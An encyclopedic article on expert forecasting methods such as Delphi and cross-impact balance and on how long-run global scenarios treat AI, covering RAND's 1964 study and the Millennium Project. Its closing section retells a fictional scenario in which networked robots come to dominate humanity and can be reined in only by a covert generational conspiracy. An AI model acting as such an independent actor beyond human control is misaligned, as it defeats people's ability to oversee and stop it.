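# Expert-Based Global Long-Run Scenarios and Their Treatment of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy

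## How experts build long-run global scenarios

Expert-based global scenarios describe how the world might develop over decades or longer, based mainly on the judgement of specialists. Governments use them in defence and foreign policy, climate researchers use them to supply their models with assumptions about society, and companies such as Royal Dutch/Shell use them in planning. The field took its modern form in the early 1960s at RAND, a research institute in California. RAND's 1964 forecast was the first large study to question a panel of experts by post, using a set procedure.

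The cases below are seven studies or groups of studies: RAND's 1964 forecast, the Millennium Project's scenarios for the years 3000 and 2050, the US intelligence reports on global trends, the UK defence scenarios to 2055, the scenarios to 2100 that climate researchers use, expert forecasts of long-run economic growth, and a recent group of studies that begin with advanced AI. All rely on expert judgement and either cover the world or have users around the world. They look ahead between a few years and a thousand. They differ widely in what they assume about artificial intelligence, and how they were built matters here because a procedure can only combine what its builders put into it.

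### Scenarios and forecasts

A *scenario* is an internally consistent account of one way the future could go. It is usually one of a set and usually has no probability attached. A *forecast* is a statement that something will happen by a given date, or with a given probability, and someone can later score it. The *horizon* is the last year that a study covers. A *driver* is a force, such as population or technology, that researchers treat as shaping the future. *Expert elicitation* is any structured procedure for drawing judgements or probabilities from specialists. Others use these terms more loosely. For example, Lena Börjeson and her colleagues, in a typology summarised in the online notes *scenario methods*, count forecasts as one kind of scenario, alongside explorative and normative ones.

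The difference between a forecast and a set of scenarios matters once the target year arrives. If a forecaster states that a crew will land on Mars by 2040, anyone can check in 2041. But if a team publishes four scenarios for 2040 and a crew lands on Mars in only one of them, at least one scenario will be right about the landing whatever happens, and the team never said which one to expect. If none of the four closely resembles 2040, the team can reply that it never claimed to cover everything. *Projections of Earth's technosphere* (Haqq-Misra, Profitiliotis and Kopparapu, 2024) presents ten scenarios for the next thousand years and explicitly makes no claim about what the future will be like or how likely any of the ten is.

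A set of scenarios can fail by leaving out something that turned out to matter. A critic who makes this objection has to argue that a well-informed group could have thought of the missing thing at the time. If experts assign probabilities to a set of scenarios that covers every possibility, the set becomes a forecast, and the ordinary scoring rules for forecasts apply.

### Delphi

RAND's researchers reasoned that experts who agree are more likely to be right than laymen, but they distrusted meetings, where the loudest voice can win and people dislike abandoning in public what they have just said. Their answer was the Delphi survey, in which anonymous experts answer, see a summary of the group's answers and reasons, and may revise over several rounds. Gordon, in *The Delphi Method*, explains it with an invented question about the date of the first crewed landing on Mars. (Theodore Gordon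 was a co-author of the 1964 study.)

In the first round each panellist names a date, and the researchers work out the range. In the second round everyone sees the range, and those at either end reconsider and give reasons. Someone with a very late date might write that robots can do whatever people could do there, so nobody will pay to send people. The third questionnaire gives the new group estimate and these reasons, without names, and panellists may rebut them. One might argue, for example, that certain engineering work does need people on the spot. In the fourth round panellists see the arguments and the emerging consensus and reassess their dates a last time. Fewer rounds are often enough. OTexts' *The Delphi method*, part of an online forecasting textbook, gives the usual number as two or three and warns that experts drop out as rounds accumulate.

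Gordon regards anonymity and feedback as the two essential elements of a Delphi. Dalkey (1969), in the RAND report *The Delphi Method*, adds a third, a statistical summary such as the median in place of a negotiated group answer. The median is always at least as close to the truth as half the panel, because if the truth lies above the median, every answer below the median is further off, and vice versa. This is a low standard of accuracy. Dalkey points out that a group holds at least as much misinformation as any one member, and that whether pooling helps depends on how the answers are pooled.

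In 1968, Dalkey compared face-to-face discussion with anonymous feedback, using students from the University of California, Los Angeles, as the experts and almanac facts as the questions. Fourteen groups of 11 to 30 people gave about 13,000 answers to some 350 questions. More often than not, discussion made a group's estimate less accurate and anonymous feedback made it more accurate. Dalkey also found that larger groups agreed more closely with one another, which made their answers more reliable but not necessarily more accurate, since two panels can agree and both be wrong.

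These experiments support Delphi as a way of pooling partial knowledge. They provide weaker support for using it to forecast 2050, because they used almanac questions, whose answers are already known and which a panellist may partly remember. Dalkey distinguished knowledge from opinion, which has some evidence behind it, and from speculation, which has almost none. He conceded that much long-range forecasting is opinion at best.

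The results also depend heavily on who is on the panel. Most Delphi studies use 15 to 35 people, whom the organisers find through publications, institutions and recommendations from other panellists. Gordon notes that relying on recommendations can lead to a clique. He also stresses that the result is a synthesis of one group's opinion and does not predict what a second panel would say. He values the ideas a Delphi produces, including the arguments for extreme positions that the group did not accept.

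*Real-Time Delphi* replaces the rounds of a conventional Delphi with a continuous online questionnaire. Each expert answers, sees the group's current answers and reasons, and can revise at any time until the survey closes. The Millennium Project, an international futures research organisation, uses it because a conventional Delphi can take months. Gordon (2007), in *Energy forecasts using a "Roundless" approach to running a Delphi study*, reported that one of the first applications produced information as rich as the slower method does, though he was judging his own study, and judged richness rather than accuracy. A reader commenting on i2Insights' *Modifying the Delphi method with continuous real-time data analysis* notes that early participants see the views of only a handful of people and late ones see nearly the whole panel's, whereas everyone in a conventional Delphi reacts to the same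 summary. An early cluster of answers could therefore pull later ones towards it.

### The two-axis workshop

Either form of Delphi produces dates, probabilities and arguments, which someone must then turn into stories. The most familiar way to do this is a workshop. Participants list the drivers that affect their question and rank them by importance and uncertainty. They pick two drivers that rank high on both and do not simply move together, then draw them as crossed axes. For example, if the axes are international cooperation (strong or weak) and economic growth (fast or slow), the four quadrants represent four different worlds. The group names each world, decides how the remaining drivers would behave in it, and writes a narrative that leads there from the present.

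The approach belongs to a family that scenario researchers call intuitive logics, because it relies on the group's sense of which developments fit together. Weimer-Jehle, Vögele and colleagues (2020), in *Socio-technical energy scenarios*, compared 16 energy studies that pair stories with computer models. Two of them used scenario axes, one on decentralised energy in Britain to 2050 and one on Irish emissions to 2020, and each produced four stories.

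Four stories are easy to remember and discuss, which explains much of the method's appeal, but they leave out most of the possible combinations of drivers. Ten drivers with two states each allow 1,024 combinations. Two axes sort these into four quadrants of 256, and the workshop writes up one combination from each quadrant, usually without recording why it rejected the other 255. If a driver isn't chosen as an axis, as advanced AI easily might not be, it becomes background, and the writers give it whatever state suits the story. Weimer-Jehle and colleagues report a related complaint from environmental research, where teams used rather simple stories as inputs to elaborate physical models, although the social dynamics in the stories were just as hard to analyse.

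### Morphological analysis

*Morphological analysis* deals with the neglected combinations by writing all of them down. The analyst lists the possible states of each driver and then discards combinations that cannot occur together. Haqq-Misra and colleagues used it to ask what human technology might look like from space in a thousand years. One of their two tables has three drivers:

- the economy, with scarcity or without it
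- politics, with rule by one, by few, by all or by none
- society, either hierarchical or distributed

That makes 2 × 4 × 2 = 16 combinations. To judge them, the team scored each of the 20 possible pairs of states from 0 (no consistency) to 3 (high consistency). Eight pairs, including rule by one with a distributed society, scored below 2, and the team dropped every combination that contained any of them. This eliminated all combinations with rule by none and left three: scarcity with rule by one and a hierarchy, scarcity with rule by few and a hierarchy, and plenty with rule by all in a distributed society.

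The second table covers technology, with five drivers and 360 combinations. Here the researchers kept only pairs with the top score of 3, and 11 combinations were left. Combining the two tables and merging similar results gave the final ten scenarios. (A language model drafted arguments for and against each pair, and the researchers corrected its errors and made the decisions.)

This method is far easier to audit than a workshop because a critic can object to a specific pair. It still relies on judgement, though, in choosing the drivers, scoring the pairs and setting the cut-off. Applying the stricter cut-off to the first table as well could only have removed more pairs. The scores also work as vetoes, either admitting or excluding each pair, so the method cannot represent three mild pressures together outweighing one strong one.

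### Cross-impact balance

Wolfgang Weimer-Jehle of the University of Stuttgart designed *cross-impact balance* to find combinations of driver states that support one another. Experts score how strongly each driver's state favours or hinders the states of the others, usually with a whole number from −3 (strongly hinders) to +3 (strongly favours), and the method adds up the scores. According to Weimer-Jehle and colleagues, a typical study has 10 to 20 drivers with two to four states each, which gives thousands to billions of combinations.

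Ross and Ross (2026), in *AI-Simulated Expert Panels for Socio-Technical Scenarios and Decision Guidance*, a paper that has not gone through peer review, state the rule compactly. In simpler notation than theirs, write $s_i$ for the state that a combination gives to driver $i$, and $w(s_i, b)$ for the matrix score of its influence on $b$, one of the possible states of driver $j$. Adding up these scores from all the other drivers gives the impact sum of $b$:

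$$S(b) = \sum_{i \neq j} w(s_i, b)$$

The combination is consistent if each driver's selected state has an impact sum at least as high as that of any of the driver's other states.

An invented example illustrates the rule. Its drivers are international cooperation (strong or weak), economic growth (fast or slow) and the rollout of new technology (managed or unmanaged). Each row below gives one state's influence on the states in the column headings.

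| Influence of | Strong coop. | Weak coop. | Fast growth | Slow growth | Managed rollout | Unmanaged rollout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong cooperation | – | – | +3 | −3 | +2 | −2 |
| Weak cooperation | – | – | −1 | +1 | −2 | +2 |
| Fast growth | +1 | −1 | – | – | −1 | +1 |
| Slow growth | −1 | +1 | – | – | +1 | −1 |
| Managed rollout | +2 | −2 | −2 | +2 | – | – |
| Unmanaged rollout | −2 | +2 | +2 | −2 | – | – |

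Take strong cooperation, fast growth and managed rollout. Strong cooperation receives +1 from fast growth and +2 from managed rollout, so its impact sum is +3. Fast growth receives +3 from cooperation and −2 from managed rollout, which makes +1. Managed rollout receives +2 and −1, which also makes +1. In this matrix every favourable score has an equal and opposite score for the alternative state, so a positive sum means that the chosen state beats its rival and a negative sum means that it loses. All three sums are positive, and the combination supports itself. The same additions for all eight combinations give:

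| Cooperation, growth, rollout | Sum for cooperation | Sum for growth | Sum for rollout | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong, fast, managed | +3 | +1 | +1 | Supports itself |
| Strong, fast, unmanaged | −1 | +5 | −1 | Fails |
| Strong, slow, managed | +1 | −1 | +3 | Fails |
| Strong, slow, unmanaged | −3 | −5 | −3 | Fails |
| Weak, fast, managed | −3 | −3 | −3 | Fails |
| Weak, fast, unmanaged | +1 | +1 | +3 | Supports itself |
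| Weak, slow, managed | −1 | +3 | −1 | Fails |
| Weak, slow, unmanaged | +3 | −1 | +1 | Fails |

One expert's revision of a single influence can change which futures a study reports, as the last row shows. A workshop would probably keep this combination, since weak cooperation, slow growth and unmanaged technology make a natural gloomy story. It fails because the invented experts believed that unmanaged rollout speeds up growth (+2) more than weak cooperation slows it (−1). If the +2 were lowered to +1, and the matching −2 raised to −1, the two growth states would tie, so the gloomy combination would pass and there would be three survivors. If the influence of unmanaged rollout on growth were scored 0, the gloomy combination would replace the one with fast growth.

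An analyst can also use a failed combination by switching every driver in it to its best-supported state and repeating the step until nothing changes. In the example, the gloomy combination moves to weak, fast and unmanaged, while strong, slow and managed moves to strong, fast and managed. The other four never settle and end up alternating between two combinations. The number of combinations that lead to a survivor is the width of its basin.

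*Polycrisis Core Model* (Homer-Dixon, Lawrence and colleagues, 2025) applies this approach to the world in 2040. Its model has 11 drivers with 45 states in total and over 1,800 scored influences. Of the 4.05 million possible combinations of states, 11 are consistent. Nine of these are very similar, and the paper groups them as "Illiberal Decline", a future of poverty, authoritarian rule and violence. Over three million combinations lead to one of these nine. About half a million lead to the tenth, a general collapse, and only about ten thousand lead to the eleventh, a much better world with strong democracy and guided growth.

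Homer-Dixon and colleagues call the consistent combinations the world's most probable futures, because such states would reinforce themselves and last. The arithmetic does not establish this. A basin's width counts combinations as if each were equally likely at the start, and the count depends on how finely the modellers divided each driver. Splitting one state into two would change the widths without any change in the world. The combination with the widest basin also has a consistency value of 0, which means that at least one of its states only ties with a rival. The team argues that errors in a carefully built matrix are largely unbiased and should cancel out. That may be true of random errors but not of beliefs the scorers share, and the team did its own scoring. It concedes that no team can reflect every worldview, and it plans to publish the matrix so that others can enter their own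 numbers. The model's coarseness matters for AI in particular, because its only driver for information technology has three states (limited, managed and unmanaged rollout), and whatever the team believes about AI has to fit into one of them.

### Four meanings of validation

Authors who call a set of scenarios validated may mean any of four things, and the word alone does not reveal which.

The morphological and cross-impact checks establish *internal consistency*, meaning that a scenario does not contradict the judgements behind it. Those judgements may be false, and Ross and Ross add that even a consistent combination need not make a coherent story. In *Cross-Impact Balances (CIB) for Scenario Analysis*, Weimer-Jehle (2023) lists as one limit of his method that it studies mental models of reality, not reality itself.

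*Review by other experts* can catch factual mistakes, missing drivers and implausible steps, and it shows that informed people outside the team find the work acceptable. If the reviewers read the same literature and know the same people as the team, their approval is weaker evidence than it seems, and they will all miss a development that nobody in the field expects.

*Later comparison with events* can show whether a dated, clearly worded statement was true. It works badly on vague statements, which a generous reader can match to almost anything, and nobody alive today can use it to check a claim about the world a thousand years from now. It also provides little evidence about whether a single probability was reasonable. An expert who gave an event a 30% chance may have been sensible even if the event happened.

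Judging experts' probabilities requires many forecasts, because the test is *calibration*, or how closely the stated probabilities match how often the events happen. Of all the events to which a well-calibrated panel gives a 70% chance, about 70% occur. Calibration can show whether to take experts' confidence at face value, but a well-calibrated panel can still be uninformative, for instance if it gives the historical average for everything. Calibration cannot be measured for scenarios without probabilities. Few experts will see many of their fifty-year forecasts resolved, so evidence about calibration tends to come from shorter-term questions. Using it for long-run forecasts assumes that skill over two years carries over to fifty.

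### AGI, autonomy and the role of AI

*Artificial general intelligence* (AGI) here means AI that does most intellectual work at least as well as people, except where a study gives its own definition. *Autonomy* is the degree to which a system acts without human approval of each step, up to pursuing aims that people did not set or cannot stop. Haqq-Misra and colleagues use a coarser scale, in which third-order technology consists of fully autonomous technological agents that interact with the world with no human in the loop. They place the present at second order, and four of their 11 surviving technology combinations reach third order.

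A study can assume AGI, which concerns what a system can do, without assuming autonomy, which concerns what it does unsupervised. For example, a very capable system might only answer questions. The reverse is also possible, since a fairly simple system might run unattended for years.

To compare studies that share no vocabulary, this reference sorts their treatment of AI into four roles. The classification is its own, and none of the studies uses it. An electricity grid can illustrate the roles:

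- **Absent.** The study describes the future grid without mentioning AI, or without giving it any effect on the outcome.
- **Tool.** Engineers consult software that predicts demand, and they decide what to do.
- **Agent acting on delegated authority.** The operator lets software switch lines and buy power within set limits, and can withdraw that permission.
- **Independent actor.** The software pursues aims that nobody gave it, or carries on when people try to stop it.

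Control, not skill, separates the last two roles. One study may contain several roles because its scenarios can differ. "Absent" describes what the authors wrote, not what they believed about machines.

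## RAND's 1964 long-range forecast by expert panels

In 1963 and 1964, RAND used the Delphi survey to ask experts in six fields what they expected to happen over the next fifty years. In *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study*, Gordon and Helmer (1964) argued that governments were already planning schools, cities and weapons decades ahead based on guesses about the future. Until a proper theory existed, they thought it better to collect these guesses systematically from people who knew the subject.

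The six panels covered scientific breakthroughs, population, automation, space, the prevention of war, and weapon systems. Gordon and Helmer approached about 150 people, and 82 answered at least one questionnaire. Of these, 35 worked at RAND, 7 were RAND consultants and 40 were outsiders, including the science fiction writers Isaac Asimov and Arthur C. Clarke and the mathematician Richard Hamming. The group included 20 engineers, 17 physical scientists, 14 mathematicians and logicians, 12 economists and 9 social scientists. Gordon and Helmer do not say who sat on which panel.

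### From questions to dates

Each panel received four questionnaires, about two months apart. In the first round, members of the science panel, for example, listed 49 breakthroughs they thought both urgent and feasible within fifty years. In the second round, each panellist divided 100 percentage points among a series of future periods for every item. The researchers used these answers to work out the year by which each panellist gave the item an even chance. They then took the median of these years and the two quartiles, which mark off the middle half of the answers. For reliable weather forecasts, the median was 1975 and the middle half ran from 1972 to 1988.

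In the third round, the researchers announced a consensus on 10 of the 49 items and asked anyone who strongly disagreed to explain why. They also picked 17 contested items for another set of estimates. The fourth questionnaire presented the majority's view alongside the minority's reasons. On the automation panel, for instance, one respondent argued that machines would master intelligence tests sooner than most expected, because problems such as pattern recognition would be solved first. Another thought machines would take longer to interpret medical symptoms, partly because bacteria and viruses adapt, so diagnostic judgements would need constant revision.

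The automation panel was small, and its membership changed from round to round. It returned 10, 10, 15 and 19 questionnaires in the four rounds. The participation rates in the appendix imply a total of 26 people, of whom 4 answered every round and 11 answered only one. Some were volunteers from other panels, because Gordon and Helmer sent everyone all six sets of questions and accepted any that were returned.

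### The automation forecasts

The panel's final list had 25 developments. Gordon and Helmer charted them in order of median date but printed exact figures for only a few. In that order, office work and translation fall between air traffic control (1974) and automatic management decisions (1979).

| Development | Median date | Middle half of answers |
|---|---|---|
| Automation of office work and services that displaces 25% of the current workforce | Between 1974 and 1979 | Shown only as a bar on the chart |
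| Automatic language translator with correct grammar | Between 1974 and 1979 | Shown only as a bar on the chart |
| Widespread automatic decision-making at management level, for industrial and national planning | 1979 | 1977–1997 |
| A machine that comprehends standard IQ tests and scores above 150 | 1990 | 1984–2000 |
| A direct link between brain and computer that extends a person's intelligence | 2010 | 1985–2600 |

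The science panel also dated the link between brain and computer. Its median was 2020, and its middle half ran from 1990 to "never".

In the second questionnaire, the item on machine intelligence read "computing machines becoming the most significant intelligence on earth", and the quartile range of the answers extended to "never". For the third round, Gordon and Helmer replaced it with a machine that comprehends intelligence tests and scores above 150. The median answer was 1995, with a quartile range from 1985 to 2025. For the fourth round, they explained that "comprehends" meant only that the machine could respond to questions printed in English, perhaps with diagrams. The median then moved to 1990, and the quartile range shrank to 16 years.

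Gordon and Helmer offer this as an example of clearer wording producing agreement. The new wording was clearer, but it changed the question. A machine could score 150 on a printed test and have no significance outside the laboratory. The rewording also removed the only item on the automation list that compared machines' standing in the world with that of people. The science panel had the same item among its 49, but it is missing from the 31 that Gordon and Helmer published.

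The remaining items mostly treat AI as a tool. Translators, automatic libraries and legal search help people who then decide for themselves, and the test-taking machine only answers questions. The brain link extends a person but leaves that person in charge. Automatic management decisions go further, because a firm or ministry would let the machine choose, making it an agent with delegated authority. The robot sentries on the weapons panel's list would also be agents of this kind. The item closest to an independent actor is computers built on a production line "with motivation by education", which the chart places between 1979 and 1990. Nobody specified whose aims such a computer would acquire, and none of the 25 items addresses whether people could switch it off.

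The panel worried more about jobs than about control. Almost all the panelists considered unemployment from automation a very serious problem. A third expected social upheaval, but most believed countermeasures would prevent severe disruption. Of ten countermeasures, the panel rated creating new kinds of employment and retraining displaced workers highest. The lowest-rated was a law protecting household and service jobs from automation, which the panel considered ineffective, undesirable and unlikely. One respondent wrote that the level of technology had no bearing on the level of employment.

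### Three pictures of the future

Gordon and Helmer used "forecasting" to mean mapping out several possible futures rather than predicting one. But they drew a single picture for each of the years 1984, 2000 and 2100, by selecting the items they considered most significant from all six panels.

The forecast for 1984 describes a world of 4.3 billion people with a permanent base on the Moon, automatic translating machines, and automation ranging from service work to "some types of decision making at the management level". By 2000, it predicts "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" and a universal language produced by automated communication. For 2100, Gordon and Helmer listed developments that thoughtful people found conceivable, including a link between brain and computer, but said these did not represent a consensus.

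The pictures showed the panels' work as a whole and revealed tensions that no single panel had noticed. For example, the science panel expected plenty of synthetic food, while the automation panel doubted that the world would soon agree to share its wealth. But the pictures for 1984 and 2000 also described developments with an even chance as things that "will" happen, which overstated the panels' certainty. For developments expected by 2000, the year by which panellists were 90% confident was typically 1.8 times as far off as the year by which they gave an even chance. Something with an even chance by 1984, twenty years ahead, would therefore reach 90% only around 2000.

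Combining items makes the problem worse. If ten independent developments each had an even chance of arriving by 1984, the chance of all ten arriving by then would be about one in a thousand. Real developments are not independent, and some would have made others more likely, but Gordon and Helmer did not ask the panels about combinations and had no equivalent of the consistency checks in later scenario methods.

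The choice of years also distorted the dates. Because no picture fell between 2000 and 2100, a development expected in 2010 could not appear until the 2100 picture. Newspapers printed by facsimile in the home were placed there, though the chart puts their median no later than 2010. Computers with motivation, the item closest to autonomy, appear in none of the pictures, although their median fell well before 2000, so a reader of the summaries alone would miss them.

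In their comments on the results, Gordon and Helmer also went beyond the panel's views, suggesting that most people might become "economically useless", that earning a living might become a privilege, and that society might have to protect service jobs from automation. This last idea is close to the measure the automation panel had ranked lowest.

### What happened

*How Accurate Were Predictions for the Future?* (Bauman 2020), a short RAND article, reviews the study's forecasts. Bauman counts artificial organs, oral contraception, automatic translation and the loss of some jobs to robots among the successes. The misses she lists include gravity control and population, since the world had nearly reached the panel's 2100 figure of 8 billion by 2020.

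She checks whether each thing existed by 2020, which is a far easier test to pass than whether it arrived when the panel expected. She also credits the panels with things that already existed. Oral contraceptives had been on sale in the United States since 1960, so the forecast could only concern how cheap and effective they would become. In another case her test is too strict. She notes that no worldwide income had materialised, but the automation panel's median date for international agreements on minimum living standards was 2024. She also attributes to one panellist the idea of using gravity control to lift enemy troops off the ground, but Gordon and Helmer had added that military use themselves, to an item for which the science panel as a whole had estimated a date.

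The panel's date for translation was far too early. The European Commission was using machine translation by the late 1970s, but people had to correct its rough output. Free online services spread from the late 1990s, but reliably good grammar came only with neural networks in the mid-2010s, about four decades after the panel's date. Machine translation was widely used before it reached the quality the panel had specified. The forecast would look much more accurate if it had specified only "machine translation" rather than correct grammar.

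The forecast for office work is harder to score because "displacement" could mean unemployment or a move to another job, and the 25% could refer to office staff or to the whole workforce. If it meant a net loss of a quarter of office jobs by the late 1970s, it was wrong, since clerical employment in the United States grew during that decade. Bauman observes that robots have eliminated some jobs, but this supports a much weaker claim than the panel's dated forecast.

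The panel put *automatic management decisions* by firms and by national economic planners in one item with a single date. Whether that forecast came true depends on what counts as a decision. Software now routinely reorders stock or sets prices within limits, and some of this was already feasible in the 1970s, but national governments do not leave economic planning to software. The forecast can therefore be partly right for firms and wrong for states.

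No machine in 1990 or 2000 could read an unfamiliar printed intelligence test with diagrams and answer it at the level the panel described. General-purpose models that accept both text and images arrived in the early 2020s. Their scores are difficult to compare with a person's because their training data may include published test questions and the scoring norms come from people. Even if these models are counted as fulfilling the forecast, they arrived more than two decades after the panel's upper-quartile date.

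The *brain link* has so far matched only half of the panel's description. Since the mid-2000s, implants have let a small number of paralysed people move cursors or robotic arms. These implants restore lost abilities, whereas the panel imagined a link that would extend intelligence.

The panel did better on storing and finding information. It expected automatic searches of legal information in the later 1970s, and Lexis, a commercial legal search service, opened in 1973. Such systems needed faster machines and large files, whereas grammatical translation and test-taking needed advances in method that nobody had yet made. Gordon and Helmer had warned at the outset that a study like theirs could narrow down the dates of developments that could be extrapolated from the present, but could not hope to uncover unexpected breakthroughs.

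### Sackman's critique and the case for Delphi

Delphi spread quickly after 1964 to companies and governments in the United States, Europe, the Soviet Union and Japan. In *Delphi Assessment*, a RAND review written for the US Air Force, Sackman (1974) examined about 150 Delphi studies and compared the usual procedure with professional standards for questionnaires and experiments on people. He concluded that Delphi was unreliable and scientifically unvalidated, and recommended that institutions stop using it until experiments had established its principles. He was more careful about the results of past studies, calling it "suggested, but not proven" that most were probably unreliable.

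One of Sackman's objections is that vague questions produce ambiguous answers. Gordon and Helmer had already acknowledged this problem in their 1964 study. They thought perhaps a majority of their questions were ambiguous, and they admitted asking for a single date for things that happen gradually. One respondent had complained that people who agreed about everything could still give opposite answers because they read the question differently. Precise wording would help, but Gordon and Helmer feared that legalistic questions would drive respondents away.

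Sackman also objected that Delphi researchers had no systematic way to define or choose "experts", and that experts' results were often indistinguishable from laymen's. The 1964 study supports his objection about selection. More than half of the respondents had ties to RAND, and Gordon and Helmer acknowledged that less informed answers had diluted the specialists' answers. They proposed that future panellists rate their own competence on each question. No panel of laymen answered the same questions, so the study cannot show whether expertise helped.

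The most damaging criticism of Delphi is that it produces "manipulated group suggestion rather than real consensus". When the researchers repeated a question in 1964, the range covering the middle half of the answers typically narrowed to about five-eighths of its original width, and to 73% on the automation panel. Gordon and Helmer regarded this as reasonably satisfactory convergence. But the wording of the questions and the people answering them had both changed between rounds, so nobody can tell how much of the narrowing came from persuasion. Answers to the intelligence-test item fell in an unusually narrow range for something 26 years away, and the predicted date was wrong by decades.

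Dalkey's 1968 experiments favoured anonymous feedback but used only almanac facts. Dalkey and Brown (1971) then tried real forecasts in *Comparison of Group Judgment Techniques with Short-Range Predictions and Almanac Questions*. In May 1969 they asked 151 students, in eight groups, about economic, demographic and political events up to about six months ahead, and later found satisfactory answers to 32 of the 40 questions. After one round of feedback, 35% of the group answers had improved, 54% were unchanged and 11% had become worse, compared with 25% that had become worse on almanac questions.

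This is evidence for Delphi, but the gain was small. Dalkey and Brown measured a group's error as

$$E = \left|\ln\frac{\text{group median}}{\text{true value}}\right|$$

so an error of 1 means that the median is too high or too low by a factor of about 2.7. In the groups that gave single estimates, the average error fell from 1.00 to 0.96, or from a factor of about 2.7 to one of about 2.6.

Opinions converged much more than that. Dalkey and Brown divided each error by the spread of the answers and found that this ratio rose on 29 of the 32 questions, typically by a factor of 1.8. After seeing the summary, the students agreed more closely than their accuracy warranted, an effect Dalkey and Brown called overconvergence. This is what Sackman meant about mistaking agreement for knowledge. It is a reason to distrust the narrow ranges of 1964, though students forecasting a few months ahead are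 an imperfect guide to specialists forecasting decades ahead.

Some results of the same experiment also supported Delphi. Groups whose first answers were widely spread tended to have larger errors (a correlation of 0.63), and groups that rated themselves as more competent tended to have smaller ones (−0.60). Disagreement before feedback may therefore be a useful warning of error. On this evidence, a Delphi study should publish its first-round spread and the panellists' self-ratings with the final consensus.

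A different worry came from one of the 1964 panellists, who pointed out that publishing a forecast can change the outcome and thought this made the exercise circular. Gordon and Helmer answered with a short argument. Let $f(x)$ be the probability that an event will happen once people have heard that its probability is $x$. A consistent forecast is a value $x_0$ for which

$$f(x_0) = x_0$$

If a warning spurs people to prevent an event, the event's true probability after a forecast of $x$ might be $f(x) = 0.6 - 0.5x$. Announcing 60% would then reduce the probability to 30% and make the forecast wrong, but announcing 40% would make the probability 40%, as forecast. If $f$ is continuous, at least one accurate forecast always exists, but to find it a panellist would have to know how the public will react. Gordon and Helmer also admitted that respondents might shade their answers to influence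 events.

Their main defence was that planners will use somebody's judgement about the distant future in any case, and that committees and lone advisers have the same faults, often to a greater degree. Sackman did not test this claim, since he expressly left out any systematic comparison with other forecasting techniques, such as trend extrapolation and simulation. He replied in effect that convenience and low cost do not matter if the results are untrustworthy. The disagreement depends on how the forecast is used. Dalkey's experiments give a planner who must choose between a Delphi median and one adviser's hunch some reason to prefer the median. That is not a reason to treat 1990 as the year in which a machine would pass an intelligence test. Sackman himself was willing to keep Delphi as an informal way of exploring a problem.

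## The Millennium Project's scenarios for the years 3000 and 2050

Theodore Gordon, who co-wrote RAND's 1964 forecast, and fellow American futurist Jerome Glenn founded the Millennium Project in 1996. According to Erwin's *Additional Reading*, a short summary of one of the Project's studies, it began under the American Council for the United Nations University and became independent in 2009. The Project works through "Nodes", groups of people and institutions, mostly one per country, that find panellists and run workshops. The Millennium Project (2026) counts more than 70 Nodes and over 4,500 experts who have taken part in its research. Because the Nodes choose many of the panellists, the Project risks recruiting the kind of clique Gordon warned about.

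### Nineteen factors for the next thousand years

The Project normally looks 25 to 50 years ahead, but in 1999 and 2000 it worked with the Foundation for the Future, a non-profit organisation, to look a thousand years ahead. The futures researcher Sohail Inayatullah describes the Foundation's Humanity 3000 seminars as meetings of scientists, social scientists and futurists from around the world. Seminar participants formed the core of the panel, and the organisers added people recommended by the Nodes or found through literature and internet searches.

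The Millennium Project's *Very Long-Range Scenarios* (2012) explains the procedure. In the first of two rounds, panellists rated 19 factors from 1 to 5 on three questions: how plausible it was that the factor would influence the human condition in a thousand years, how important that influence would be, and how far policy or money could change the factor's course. They also described how each factor might develop over 100, 500 and 1,000 years, with special attention to unexpected consequences. The Project multiplied the average ratings:

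$$\text{index} = \text{plausibility} \times \text{importance} \times \text{influence}$$

The highest possible index is 125. Seven of the 19 factors show how the ranking came out.

| Rank | Factor | Plausibility | Importance | Influence | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Human–environment dynamics | 4.11 | 4.16 | 4.10 | 70.1 |
| 2 | Human genetics | 4.30 | 3.95 | 4.10 | 69.7 |
| 4 | Nanotechnology | 4.31 | 3.81 | 3.93 | 64.6 |
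| 6 | Increasing intelligence | 3.67 | 4.02 | 3.55 | 52.4 |
| 8 | Control of forces that could destroy humanity | 2.89 | 4.34 | 3.79 | 47.5 |
| 9 | Conscious technology | 3.55 | 3.55 | 3.74 | 47.0 |
| 17 | Extraterrestrial contact | 2.36 | 3.88 | 2.81 | 25.7 |

AI is not listed as a separate factor. The nearest factors are "increasing intelligence", which in the resulting scenarios covers both people and machines, and "conscious technology", the merging of people and machines. The index measures what deserves attention rather than what will probably happen, so a factor that people cannot influence scores low even if it is likely and important. Multiplying the ratings also treats a 4 ("almost certain") as twice a 2 ("maybe"), which the labels do not justify.

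Glenn and Gordon then each wrote three scenarios, drawing on the panel's descriptions. The panel commented on the drafts in the second round, and the journal *Futures* published them with an invitation to respond. Glenn and Gordon then revised them. Nobody tested whether the parts of each scenario were consistent with one another, as a morphological analysis would. The ranking also had little influence on the choice of topics. Extraterrestrial contact ranked 17th of the 19 factors but received a whole scenario, as did time travel, which was not among the factors.

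### The Rise and Fall of the Robot Empire

This scenario, which Gordon wrote for *Millennium 3000 Scenarios* (Gordon and Glenn, 2000), is a history told in the year 3000. It begins with twenty-first-century demand for machines to do dull, dangerous and repetitive work. Robots then become far more capable because nanotechnology provides molecular-scale computers and an international project to map the brain's neurons and synapses gives AI researchers a physical model to work from. Robots clear mines, clean sewers, till fields and assist surgeons. A catalogue from the year 2200 lists more than 100 million robots of 575,567 types. By then they repair and copy themselves, understand ordinary language, and cope with situations their designers did not foresee. They generally obey a set of Laws of Robotics, at first by custom and later because legislation requires it.

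The decisive change comes in 2235, when communications networks link most of the world's robots through common programs, so that "What one knew, all knew." Most owners welcome this because it makes every machine cleverer at little cost. Robots become teachers, artists, politicians and "shepherds of the less adept humans". A caste system develops in which the machines tolerate people and rather pity them. As resources grow scarce, they go to whoever can use them most efficiently, usually the robots.

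In Gordon's scenario, the robots become dominant through a long series of convenient decisions by their owners, followed by a competition that people lose. The robots have no plan of conquest. When people ask what the machines are evolving towards, the answer is "doing their jobs better". The robots explore the stars and seem to enjoy life.

The robots' rule ends because people resent their own inferiority and begin to ask, around 2500, whether God intended it. A force of "cyber commandos", led by hereditary "general-priests", studies the robots' mechanical and emotional weaknesses. Over three generations it secretly removes their ability to copy themselves. The robot population stops growing, and leadership gradually passes back to people. By 3000 humans control the robots again, but hardly any unaltered humans remain. Most people have machine parts or modified genes, and only a religious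 minority refuses them.

In this report's terms, the robots start as tools and become agents acting on delegated authority. They end as independent actors, because their owners can take back that authority only through a conspiracy lasting three generations.

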